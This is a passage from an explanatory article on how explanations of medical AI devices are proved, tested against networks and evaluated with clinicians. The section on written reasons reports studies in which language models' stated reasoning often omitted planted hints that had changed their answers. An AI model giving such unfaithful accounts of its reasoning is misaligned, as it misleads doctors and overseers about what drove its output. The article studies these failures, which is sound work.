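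IAIA-BL can show the radiologist the lesion with the matching areas highlighted, the prototypes they resemble, the similarity scores and the points for each margin type. If the device classifies a margin as spiculated because it resembles a prototype with obvious spikes, and the lesion has none, the radiologist has a specific reason to doubt the result. Correcting the result is harder than in the pigment example. The cancer equation uses raw margin scores with no fixed upper or lower limit, so the maker would have to decide which number means "not spiculated".

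Both kinds of device let a user overrule a step, and the user may be wrong. If the pigment really was irregular, setting it to 0 would lower the probability of a dangerous mole to 0.29. A correction also may not change what happens to the patient. Barnett and colleagues note that doctors recommend a biopsy for any breast lesion with more than a 2 per cent chance of cancer, so the patient would have one whether the device gave a probability of 5 or 95 per cent.

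## What can be proved about explanations

Examples cannot guarantee that a claim holds for every case in scope, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. Some proofs published since 2020 establish limits on what users can learn from an explanation, while others certify the explanation of a single output.

### Two alarms with the same attributions

Take two alarms that use raised lactate and low blood pressure. Alarm A sounds only if the patient has both signs, while alarm B sounds if the patient has either. For a patient with both signs, compared with a baseline of neither, Shapley values give each sign 0.5 for alarm A and also for alarm B. With A, the sign that switches second gets the credit, with B the sign that switches first, and the averages come out the same. Integrated gradients give 0.5 and 0.5 for each alarm too, if the networks compute them as

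A = max(0, a + b − 1)

B = a + b − max(0, a + b − 1)

If the patient's lactate returned to normal, alarm A would stop and alarm B would continue. A doctor who saw only the attributions could not tell which alarm would stop.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a general limit on attribution methods that are complete (the attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline) and linear (a sum of models gets the sum of their attributions). Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attributions to decide whether slightly lower lactate would lower or raise the score. Across all the models the user might face, the rule's worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which guessing also achieves. For example, someone who ignores the attributions and answers "lower" 70 per cent of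 the time will be right in 70 per cent of the cases where the score would fall and in 30 per cent of those where it would rise.

The proof is easiest to see with lactate as the only input. One model's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the patient's lactate level, and keeps rising beyond it. Another model's score rises from 0 to 3, then falls through 2 at the patient's level. Completeness requires an attribution of 2 in both models, although lowering the lactate slightly would lower the first score and raise the second. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a model can be a sum of such curves.

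The theorem applies only to types of model flexible enough to produce these curves. These include neural networks but not weighted sums, whose scores change at a constant rate that can be calculated from the attribution. The theorem is also a worst-case result. The network in a particular device may respond smoothly, so that its attributions give the right direction, but nobody can tell from the attributions alone whether it does.

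One way to avoid this problem is to give up completeness, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) criticizes as too restrictive. Neither occlusion nor the plain gradient satisfies completeness. Occlusion gives the exact effect of replacing one input with its neutral value. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but the screen doesn't show the user how small the change must be.

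Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it. A radiologist might ask how often a flag would disappear if the X-ray's exposure varied within normal limits. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 random variations are enough to estimate that frequency to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and about 18,500 to within 1 point, regardless of the network's size. At SmartChest's speed of roughly two seconds per X-ray, these tests would take about 25 minutes and ten hours respectively. But random trials will probably miss flips that occur in only one in a million variations, so ruling them out requires a proof.

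### When inputs are related

Measurements on a patient are rarely independent of one another, which also makes attributions harder to interpret. Suppose a blood analyser adds an unknown offset to every reading, and the laboratory also runs a blank sample that contains only the offset. If the patient's reading is 5 and the blank's is 2, a good network subtracts the blank from the patient's reading and gets 3. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 5 for the patient's reading and −2 for the blank. The blank receives an attribution even though it has no statistical connection with any disease, because the network cannot correct the reading without it.

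Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, LRP and counterfactuals can all give weight to suppressors, and treats this as a flaw. For someone trying to understand how the device works, though, the −2 is correct, because the network did use the blank. Reading it as a medical finding would be a mistake. On a scan, an explanation could similarly highlight a patch of healthy tissue that the network uses as a reference for brightness, and a doctor might search it for disease.

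Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable when a maker retrains a network. If two blood tests nearly always rise together, one training run may produce a network that relies mainly on the first, and another run an equally accurate network that relies mainly on the second. To be faithful to both networks, a ranking has to reverse the order of the tests. If it stays the same, it must be wrong about one network or declare a tie. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in four lines that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it puts every pair in order. The proof is short enough to check easily, so the main uncertainty is how often equally accurate medical networks differ in this way.

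Explanations of a single network can also be unstable. Suppose a device sounds an alarm when a patient's potassium level is below 3.5 or above 5.0. An explanation that points towards the nearest change in output must point down for a patient at 4.2 and up for a patient at 4.3. If the explanation varied smoothly, it would have to pass through zero at 4.25, where it would point in neither direction. So an attribution method cannot always point towards the nearest change and also give similar explanations for similar patients.

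### Sufficient reasons and how to verify them

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that settles the output by itself. If S is the set and x is the patient, then

output(x′) = output(x) for every allowed x′ in which the inputs in S keep their values from x

The full set of inputs is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for smaller ones. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a sufficient reason minimal if removing any one of its inputs would break the guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

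In the earlier example, the risk score is max(0, a + 2b − 1), the alarm sounds above 0.5, and the patient has both raised lactate and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure alone is a sufficient reason for the alarm, because the score is then 1 or 2 depending on lactate. Raised lactate alone is not sufficient, because normal blood pressure would stop the alarm, as the counterfactual showed. Lactate still has a Shapley value of 0.5 of the 2 points because Shapley values divide up the whole score, to which lactate contributed, whereas a sufficient reason concerns only whether the score stays above 0.5.

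Two cases are easy to check by hand, but measurements and pixels can take any value in a range. A verifier is software that checks the whole range at once. It starts with a between 0 and 1 and b fixed at 1, calculates that a + 2b − 1 must lie between 1 and 2, and passes those limits through the non-linear function, which leaves them unchanged. The lowest possible score is therefore 1, which proves that the score stays above 0.5 for every value of a in the range. In a larger network, the verifier carries such limits from layer to layer.

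Limits of this kind can be too loose. Suppose two neurons always output the same value, between 0 and 1, and the score is 1 plus the first output minus the second. The score is then always 1, but a verifier that records only each neuron's range can only place it between 0 and 2, so it cannot confirm that the score stays above 0.5. Approximate verifiers never certify a false claim, but they sometimes fail to certify a true one. Exact verifiers avoid this but take much more computing time.

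Sufficient reasons distinguish the two alarms that had identical attributions. Alarm A needs both signs, while either sign is sufficient for alarm B. But for B, a correct sufficient reason can still mislead. The usual procedure starts with every input fixed, frees them one at a time, and keeps an input free if the verifier proves that the output cannot change. If the software frees lactate first, it reports low blood pressure as the reason, and if it frees blood pressure first, it reports raised lactate. A doctor who saw only the first report might expect the alarm to stop once the blood pressure recovered, even though the raised lactate would keep it on.

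### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how the computation needed to explain an output grows with model size, for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

For a weighted sum, the work of finding these explanations grows slowly with the number of inputs. Suppose low blood pressure adds 3 points, raised lactate 2 and fever 1, and the alarm sounds at 4 points or more. A patient with all three signs has 6. To find the smallest change that stops the alarm, the software removes the largest contribution first. This leaves 3 points, so one change is enough. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it fixes the largest contributions first. Low blood pressure guarantees only 3 points, but adding raised lactate guarantees 5, so these two signs are sufficient. Starting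 with the largest contribution always works because each sign adds the same number of points regardless of the others.

In a multilayer network, a sign's effect depends on the other signs, so this shortcut fails. Barceló and colleagues prove the following, where "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Task | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
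|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A fast method for any NP-complete problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others, but nobody has found one. Each coNP-complete problem is the complement of an NP-complete problem, and the task is to show that no exception exists. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that even a machine that solved NP-complete problems instantly could not solve them quickly.

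The proofs rely on neurons that act as logic gates. Alarm A is one such gate, since max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 only if both inputs are 1. Another is max(0, 1 − a), which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Networks of these neurons can represent any logical formula, so software that quickly explained every network would quickly solve every logic puzzle. Under further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

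These results describe the hardest networks of each size, and a trained medical network may be much easier. The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. A computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes-or-no inputs, but it cannot try every combination of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people find interpretable. A two-question decision tree is easy to read, even though finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees in general.

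### The networks that verifiers can handle

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by freeing many pixels at once. Freeing every pixel that passes a test on its own would be unsafe. In alarm B, for example, either sign can vary harmlessly while the other stays fixed, but the alarm may stop if both vary. FAME calculates the most that each pixel could contribute towards a different answer and frees pixels only while the total stays within the current answer's lead. It then recalculates these limits and tries to free more pixels. An exact verifier can check the pixels that remain.

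The smallest network Boumazouza and colleagues tested is a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and has a little over 3,000 weights. On this network, FAME combined with an exact verifier found sufficient reasons of 114 pixels on average, out of 784, in 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels in 57 seconds for the best earlier method. The most complex network, ResNet-2B, sorts colour images of 32 × 32 pixels into ten categories and has just over 100,000 weights in its largest layer. They believe they are the first to produce formal explanations for a network of this complexity, and they used only approximate limits. Medical networks can have millions of weights and take much larger images.

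The certificates also cover only small changes to the pixels outside the sufficient reason, at most 5 per cent of the brightness range for the digits and 1 per cent for a set of traffic signs. A collapsed lung alters an X-ray far more than that, so a similar certificate for SmartChest would not show whether the flag would disappear if the lung were healthy. If no change within the limit can alter the output, the sufficient reason contains no pixels, although the network used some. Boumazouza and colleagues left such images out of their averages.

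### Whether readable designs escape the limits

Additive networks avoid some of these difficulties. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that each input has its own small network, so the most that each input can lower the score can be added together. Suppose a positive result has a lead of 5 points, and varying the four inputs within the allowed range could lower it by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6 points. The software can let the first two inputs vary, since together they lower the lead by at most 3 points, but letting the third vary as well could lower it by 7. The other two inputs form a sufficient reason, meaning that fixing them guarantees the result, and no smaller set does. A verifier needs to estimate the lowest output of each small network only precisely enough to rank the inputs, and then needs only a few checks of the whole network.

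On a breast cancer dataset, the new method took 36 seconds and gave sufficient reasons containing 4 measurements on average, while the standard procedure took 635 seconds and gave reasons containing 17. On one set of loan data, the new method was slower (318 seconds against 146), but its explanations were about a third as long.

A doctor with an additive network's curves could also try to find sufficient reasons by eye. Bassan and colleagues imitated this by checking 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve instead of using the verifier. On two financial datasets, an exact check could confirm only 31 and 25 per cent of the resulting explanations, because a curve can dip between sampled points. Plots of an additive network usually come from such samples, so even a model that people can read in full may behave in ways its plots do not show.

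The theorem on complete and linear methods still applies to the attributions of an additive network if its curves can bend. Each attribution gives only the difference between a curve's height at the patient's value and its height at the baseline. The device can avoid the problem by showing the curve itself.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups of inputs can. The extra term for the pair of signs, which made the additive version of the lactate score exact, is one such group score.

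In a concept bottleneck model, proofs are easy only for the step from the concepts to the prediction. The toy melanoma network computed 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 − 1.5 from its values for irregular pigment and blue-white veil. With the pigment value fixed at 0.9, the result is at least 0.3 whatever the veil value is, so the probability of melanoma stays above one half. Irregular pigment is therefore a sufficient reason for the prediction, and a dermatologist can check this by hand. But a convolutional network produced the 0.9 from the photograph, and the complexity results for multilayer networks apply fully to that step. Proving that the mark in the photograph, and not the shadow of a hair, was enough to produce the 0.9 would require a verifier that can handle the whole concept detector.

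### What a proof leaves to the user

Of the four abilities needed to follow a decision, proofs about a network help most with predicting how the output would change. A user can rely completely on a certificate that covers the changes they have in mind. A verified set of pixels is a sound starting point for naming the evidence, but somebody still has to work out what 114 scattered pixels represent, and other sets may also be sufficient.

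Proofs about a network do not show that its output is right or help anyone interpret that output correctly. If a verifier could have handled the Mount Sinai model, it might have proved that the traces the X-ray machine left in the image were enough for a high-risk score, whatever the lungs looked like. The proof would have been valid, but the score would still have been unsafe to use at another hospital. The proof would have protected patients only if a doctor looking at the marked pixels had recognised that they came from the machine.

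## Tests of explanations against the network

Verifiers cannot yet handle networks as large as those in many medical devices, so researchers mostly check explanations by experiment. They change the network, the scan or the training data in a known way and see whether the explanation changes as it should. Researchers can run these experiments without a clinician, on both post-hoc explanations and interpretable-by-design networks.

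### Scrambling the weights

A faithful explanation of a network's output should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the heatmap after each step. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the network connects scans with diagnoses.

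Heatmaps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed when layers of the network were randomized, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced almost the same picture however many layers were random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. A crisp outline of a lung could therefore convince a doctor even if it showed nothing about the network.

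Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result, because both multiply gradients by the pixel's brightness. If a black pixel has brightness 0 and gradient 2, and a bright pixel has brightness 0.9 and gradient 1, their attributions are 0 and 0.9. If random weights change the gradients to −1 and −2, the attributions become 0 and −1.8. A display that ignores the sign leaves the black pixel blank and colours the bright one in both cases, so the object's shape stays visible. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks of layers, although the signs had become meaningless almost at once.

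Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If an image contains only one object, trained and random networks may both respond to it, in which case their heatmaps should look alike. They paired photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the network, but suspect this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

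The test can also reward bad explanations. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise gets nearly the best possible score, since two patches of noise have nothing in common. They also showed that a faithful heatmap may change little when the later layers are scrambled, because a patch of background that the early layers ignore stays irrelevant. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than the gradient methods did, but a device maker who relied on the weight test alone would have rejected them because they did poorly on it.

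Researchers still use the weight test, including on networks built to be interpretable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heatmaps of one such network, designed to be interpretable patch by patch, changed greatly after its weights were randomised. Failing the test is a warning that needs an explanation. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass and still be uninformative, so passing establishes very little.

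### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

If a heatmap is faithful, covering the pixels it ranks highest should change the network's output most. In a deletion test, the software removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the network's score after each step. A fast fall in the score gives a small area under the curve, which is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

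The risk score max(0, a + 2b − 1) shows how this works for a patient with both raised lactate (a = 1) and low blood pressure (b = 1). Removing a sign means setting it to normal. If the software removes low blood pressure first, the score goes from 2 to 0 and stays there, so the area under the curve is 0.5 when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. If it removes lactate first, the score goes from 2 to 1 to 0 and the area is 1. The test therefore gives a better mark to any explanation that ranks blood pressure first. All six methods compared earlier do so, and they get the same mark despite their different numbers.

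The result also depends on what replaces the deleted input. If the tester substitutes values from the ward where everyone has low blood pressure, replacing the patient's blood pressure changes nothing. Removing lactate first then gives the smaller area, 1.25 against 1.75, so the explanation that won before now loses. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value in an experiment on image networks, and concludes that the two tests are unreliable in their current form.

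Scans pose a further difficulty because a chest X-ray with blacked-out patches looks like nothing in the training data. The score may fall because the network has lost its evidence or because the image is strange. Researchers have tried replacing the pixels with more realistic ones, and also deleting the highlighted pixels from all the images and retraining the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, recounts that in the retraining experiment several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking. But retraining produces a different network, so if pneumonia affects both lungs and the heatmap marks only one, the new network can learn to use the other.

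Deletion and insertion tests can disagree. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) tested methods that explain how a network outlines objects. A method that removes regions did best on deletion, as one might expect, while a gradient method with broader heatmaps did best on insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts one area from the other and repeats the evaluation with two ways of altering the image. The repetition is a sensible precaution because it shows whether a result depends on which of the two is used, though a third could still overturn the result.

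### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Localisation tests ask whether a heatmap marks the place where radiologists see the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of three drew their own so that the heatmaps could compete with human performance. One measure was intersection over union:

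IoU = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

If the heatmap and the reference each cover 100 squares and share 50, the IoU is 50/150 = 0.33. The other measure, the hit rate, is how often the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average IoU across the ten findings was 27 per cent lower than the radiologists', and its average hit rate was 29 per cent lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76 per cent lower than theirs, and did poorly on findings that were small, intricate in shape or present in several places. But on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), its IoU was 56 per cent higher than the radiologists'.

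These figures cover only heatmaps from cases where the network had correctly detected the finding. A doctor deciding whether a flag is a false alarm also needs to know about the heatmaps that accompany incorrect results.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared saliency maps with a single heatmap used for every patient, which they made by averaging the radiologists' outlines from the training and validation images. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 if a heatmap ranks every pixel inside the outline above every pixel outside it.

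| Source of the heatmap | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight methods (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average outline for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of eight methods (XRAI, which scores regions) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average outline, but it failed the weight test on both datasets. The most plausible heatmaps were therefore among those that depended least on what the network had learned. Two other methods located pneumonia better with random weights than with trained ones.

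Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate disease if the user wants to know its location. The advice is sound for that purpose, and such a network could be useful beside a device like SmartChest. However, it would not explain the first network's output, because where the second network finds a pneumothorax may have nothing to do with why the first one flagged the image.

The same gap makes poor localisation hard to interpret. A network might detect a pneumothorax by the drain already inserted to treat it. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the drain and count as a miss. In the study by Saporta and colleagues, the network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point lay on the device only 36 per cent of the time. The network may have relied on something near the devices, or Grad-CAM may have been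 too coarse to trace them. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the network or the heatmap method is responsible for poor localisation.

A readable design can help show whether the network or the map is at fault when the map highlights the wrong area. *MedicalPatchNet*, published in February 2026, describes a network that scores patches of a chest X-ray separately and combines the scores. The map consists of the same scores that produced the output, so if the highest-scoring patch lies outside the lesion, the fault must lie with the network. The network's average AUC was 0.907 on the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues had used, against 0.908 for an ordinary network, and 0.902 against 0.911 over 14 findings.

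Many researchers do not even measure localisation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review from May 2026, covers 14 studies, six of them on interpretable-by-design networks. In five of the 14, researchers judged only that the explanations looked plausible. In seven they measured explanation quality on their own data, and in two they tested it on outside data. In one benchmark that the review cites, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the lesion 41 per cent of the time.

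### When explanations disagree

A hospital that could not test faithfulness directly might check whether two explanation methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured agreement by counting how many top-ranked inputs two explanations share, and by comparing their order and signs. If one method ranks lactate, blood pressure and age highest and another ranks lactate, blood pressure and temperature highest, they agree on two of the top three inputs. Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often disagreed, including on image networks.

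Tests on medical images give similar results, although the comparisons are often informal. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* compares heatmaps from many methods on the same brain scans. Some heatmaps highlight mainly the tumour, while others highlight areas scattered across the image. For a patient with two tumour regions, one of the better methods marks three. The comparison relies on visual inspection, which shows that the heatmaps differ but not which of them matches the network's computation.

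Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice and compared each explanation method's heatmaps for the two versions, using an index that is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no shared structure. For pneumothorax, the methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax scored 0.98. A device could therefore show a doctor a noticeably different heatmap for the same X-ray after an update. Even if the new heatmap were faithful, a doctor who had learned to read the old ones would have to learn to read the new ones.

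In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) suggest that agreement between a post-hoc method and an interpretable design can help validate both. This works best if the two have little in common. For example, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, so its agreement with guided backpropagation on the edges of an organ would not help validate either method.

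### Planting a false cue

Developers hope that explanations will reveal when a network relies on the wrong evidence, as the Mount Sinai model did. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) is the best-known success. It examined networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly in images from familiar sources but much less well in images from elsewhere. The networks had partly learned to recognise where an image came from. Heatmaps highlighted text markers and image borders, and counterfactual X-rays from a generative model altered such features too.

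But DeGrave and colleagues already had reason to be suspicious, because accuracy had dropped on outside data. To test explanations fairly, researchers must plant the false cue themselves and check whether the explanation reveals it to someone who does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and examined three kinds of explanation: attributions, concept tests and lists of influential training images.

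The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially for blur, which has no obvious location. Attribution methods also sometimes highlighted a false cue that the network did not use. A clean-looking heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a network is sound, and a suspicious one does not prove that the network is faulty.

Yona and Greenfeld had obtained a more favourable result with an easier task. They added shapes to images of handwritten digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. The heatmaps correctly highlighted whichever object each network had learned to use. The shape and the digit were separate and easy to see, so the heatmaps only had to mark the right place. If a medical network relies on the sharpness of a scanner's images, there is no such object to highlight. A developer would have to vary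 the sharpness and rerun the network to find that dependence.

Someone can also deliberately manipulate an image or a network so that the explanation no longer matches the output. Zhang, Chao and colleagues confirm this for altered chest X-rays in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*.

### Concept scores that carry hidden information

A network built to be interpretable still needs testing. Madsen and colleagues quote the view that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their example is attention, a set of weights that some networks use to combine information from different words. Many researchers read those weights as explanations, but studies reached contradictory conclusions about whether they are faithful.

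The main threat to concept bottlenecks is concept leakage. Suppose two moles both have irregular pigment, and the concept detector gives one a value of 0.90 and the other 0.94. A dermatologist would read both as "present". But if the second step multiplies the value by 100, the difference adds 4 to the logit and raises the odds of melanoma about 55-fold. Joint training could lead the detector to encode something else, such as the mole's width, in the second decimal place. Checking whether it detects irregular pigment correctly would not reveal this, because both values are correct.

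Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to output two concept values, one for "this is a four" and one for "this is a five", and then gave it only other digits. Both concepts were absent from every image, so the values should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second network that received only those values still did better than guessing.

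A developer can look for leakage by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before the second step. In the mole example, both values become 1 and the hidden difference disappears. If diagnostic accuracy falls sharply after rounding, the network may have been encoding extra information in the concept values. But accuracy may also fall because rounding discards legitimate uncertainty, since 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1. Another check is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones, which made the grades less accurate in the jointly trained knee network with a small λ.

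When the two steps are trained separately, the detector receives no feedback about the diagnosis, so training does not reward it for developing a code. Its output can still contain some extra information. The digit detector in the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues was not trained to encode odd and even numbers, but its uncertainty about unfamiliar digits depended on their shape.

### Prototypes that match on something else

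The features that make a patch match a prototype may not be the ones a user sees. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNet with photographs of birds in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They showed that image compression, which leaves marks people barely notice, could change how strongly a patch matched a prototype. They also found small alterations that made a bird's head prototype match a different part of the image.

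Image compression could affect a diagnosis made with ProtoPNet. Suppose it raises the squared distance between a breast lesion and a spiculated prototype from 0.1 to 0.3. Under ProtoPNet's formula, the similarity falls from 2.4 to 1.5, although the spikes look the same to a radiologist. If all the cancer images in the training set came from a hospital that compressed its files, compression might influence the diagnosis as much as the spikes do. The radiologist would still see two spiculated lesions side by side, with no sign that compression had affected the result.

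The deliberate alterations are arguably artificial, and training on images with varied compression makes the network less sensitive to compression. But developers can only vary the properties they think of. The practical test is to change one property of a patch at a time, such as its brightness or texture, and record how the similarity changes. The 2020 method for explaining prototypes after training works this way.

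### Whether written reasons match the answer

Researchers test the reasons a language model gives by changing the question. Suppose a model reads a case and diagnoses heart failure. A researcher then adds a note that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia, and the model switches to pneumonia, giving the patient's cough as its reason. The cough was already in the original case, so it was the note that changed the answer, and an explanation that omits the note is unfaithful.

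In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on general-knowledge and science questions. They planted hints and selected cases in which the model had changed its answer to match. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. With any model, the test covers only the hints that researchers think to plant.

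Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, applied a broader version of this test to medical exam questions. They used a second language model to change or remove individual facts in a question, such as a symptom or the patient's age, and estimated how much each fact affected the answer. They then compared those effects with the facts presented as important in the written explanation. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. The second model's edits need to be checked because they could change more than the intended fact.

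Similar problems arise when a language model describes another network's output. *BreastXAgent* (2026) combines a network that classifies breast density, a Grad-CAM heatmap and a written report. Without controls, the language model made claims that the heatmap did not support. The developers therefore check each report and replace unsupported text with fixed wording. This can prevent reports from presenting a heatmap as proof of anatomy, but it cannot show that the heatmap itself is faithful to the network.

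### A scorecard from FDA scientists

In January 2026, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, proposed a common framework for assessing explanation features in medical imaging. All four authors work at the FDA's centre for medical devices, though a disclaimer makes clear that the framework does not represent FDA policy. They want each device to come with a scorecard that describes the explanation method, its intended users and its known failures, and reports results on four criteria:

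- Consistency: whether similar images receive similar explanations.
- Plausibility: whether the explanation matches what experts mark as relevant.
- Fidelity: whether the explanation matches what the network computed.
- Usefulness: whether the explanation helps clinicians perform the task.

They demonstrated the first three on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without harming anyone. They compared Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, two methods related to Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM highlights the main pattern in the network's feature maps, and Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on its output.

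Heatmaps from Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM changed noticeably with the radiation dose and with rotation of the image, even where the network's accuracy stayed the same. Ablation-CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions better. When the researchers covered the area that each heatmap highlighted most, accuracy fell for Ablation-CAM but was largely unaffected for Eigen-CAM, so they rated Ablation-CAM as more faithful. They concede that covering part of an image can lower accuracy for reasons other than hiding the evidence.

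There is still no settled way to measure fidelity. In one illustration from Lago and colleagues, covering the highlighted area left the network's prediction unchanged but greatly altered the heatmap. They interpreted this as a sign of higher fidelity, but in an ordinary deletion test the unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap.

The order of the criteria is also questionable. Lago and colleagues want an explanation method to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before any clinician assesses it, which saves experts' time. But they also note that a heatmap that exposes a flawed network can be faithful yet implausible. Such a heatmap could fail the plausibility test, and the developer might discard the explanation method when the network was at fault. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

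The framework sets no pass marks, because the acceptable level depends on the device and its task. Anyone basing a guarantee on it would have to choose and justify those levels. Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, which they think only studies with medical professionals can establish.

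## Studies of clinicians using explanations

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies published up to November 2025, which had a median of 10 evaluators each and 861 in total. Most of the studies reported that clinicians understood the AI better or trusted it more when it came with an explanation. Far fewer checked whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong outputs, a mistake called over-reliance or automation bias, and most of those that did found no clear benefit.

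### What the studies measured

Much of the research on explanations does not involve clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues excluded 192 papers after reading them in full, 90 of them because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. The table shows the results of the studies they included that measured an outcome directly, for example with a rating scale or an accuracy test.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
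|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for a method | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety (less over-reliance) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figures for understanding and trust come largely from clinicians' self-reports. Researchers typically asked clinicians to rate how clear an explanation was or to fill in a questionnaire about trust. In 21 of the 51 studies, researchers did not measure whether explanations changed what clinicians did.

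The figure for diagnostic decisions combines the effects of AI advice and explanations. If doctors work alone first and then with both, any improvement may come entirely from the advice. In one of the positive examples given by Ud Din and colleagues, neurosurgeons made most of their gains before they saw any explanation. The 23 positive results therefore probably overstate the benefit of explanations.

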